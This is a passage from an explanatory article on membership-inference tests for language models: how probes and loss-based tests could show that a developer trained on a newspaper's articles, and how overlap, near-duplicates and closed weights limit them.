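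Such a collection would also make it possible to test a claim about many texts at once, which is easier to support than a claim about one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 is almost useless for a single article. But if the newspaper compared 500 published articles with 500 similar unpublished ones, the expected difference between the average scores would be nearly three times its standard error, again assuming normal distributions. This would be fair evidence that the model trained on some of the published articles, though it wouldn't show which ones. Averaging would also make small differences in style between the two groups easier to detect, so the random split matters even more here than in a test on one text.

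### When a text counts as seen

Even a perfect test of whether a model has seen a text depends on what "seen" means. Meeus and colleagues distinguish two definitions. A *sequence*, such as a paragraph, is a member of the training data if it appears in any training document. A *document*, such as a whole article, is a member only if the document itself is in the training data. If a blog quotes two paragraphs of an article and the developer trains on the blog but not the article, only the paragraphs are members. A test that flags the paragraphs would be right about them, but would mislead a newspaper that wants to know whether the developer copied the article.

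Held-out texts often overlap with training data. Meeus and colleagues report that Duan and colleagues found that an average of 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the Pile's training text. For GitHub code, the figure was 76.9 percent. Well-known quotations from a book may appear on many websites, and a translation or close paraphrase can expose a model to an article's content without any matching sequence.

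A tester could avoid quotations by using only passages that appear nowhere else online. These passages would best identify the source of a text, but a model is also least likely to retain them, because they may have appeared only once in its training data. In CroissantLLM, the reference-model test scored 0.70 on passages planted 1,000 times and only 0.54 on those planted 10 times.

Meeus and colleagues cite evidence that a member is easier to detect when the training data also contain near-duplicates of it. A high score for a news agency report may therefore reflect the many versions of it that outlets published. Removing every non-member that overlaps with members makes the labels clearer, but it can leave non-members that no longer resemble ordinary text, as happened with the heavily filtered Pile texts. Meeus and colleagues leave open whether a realistic test should remove overlap at all.

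### Access to the model's weights

A probe needs the model's hidden states, which outsiders can obtain only if the developer has released the weights. Hu and colleagues note that models such as ChatGPT and Claude often give users only text, which rules out probes and usually also loss-based tests. Their method, VeilProbe, tries to work around this by training a separate model to imitate the target model's continuations of many texts, then using the imitator's hidden states to judge whether a text was in the target's training data. But the imitator learns about the target only through its output, so the imitator's hidden states can't reveal a trace of training that never affects that output.

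A court could order the developer of a closed model to run a probe on it, but a developer that still has the training data could search that data for the article, which would be far more reliable. Like the frequency estimates, probes are therefore most useful for models with public weights and secret training data, such as Meta's Llama models.
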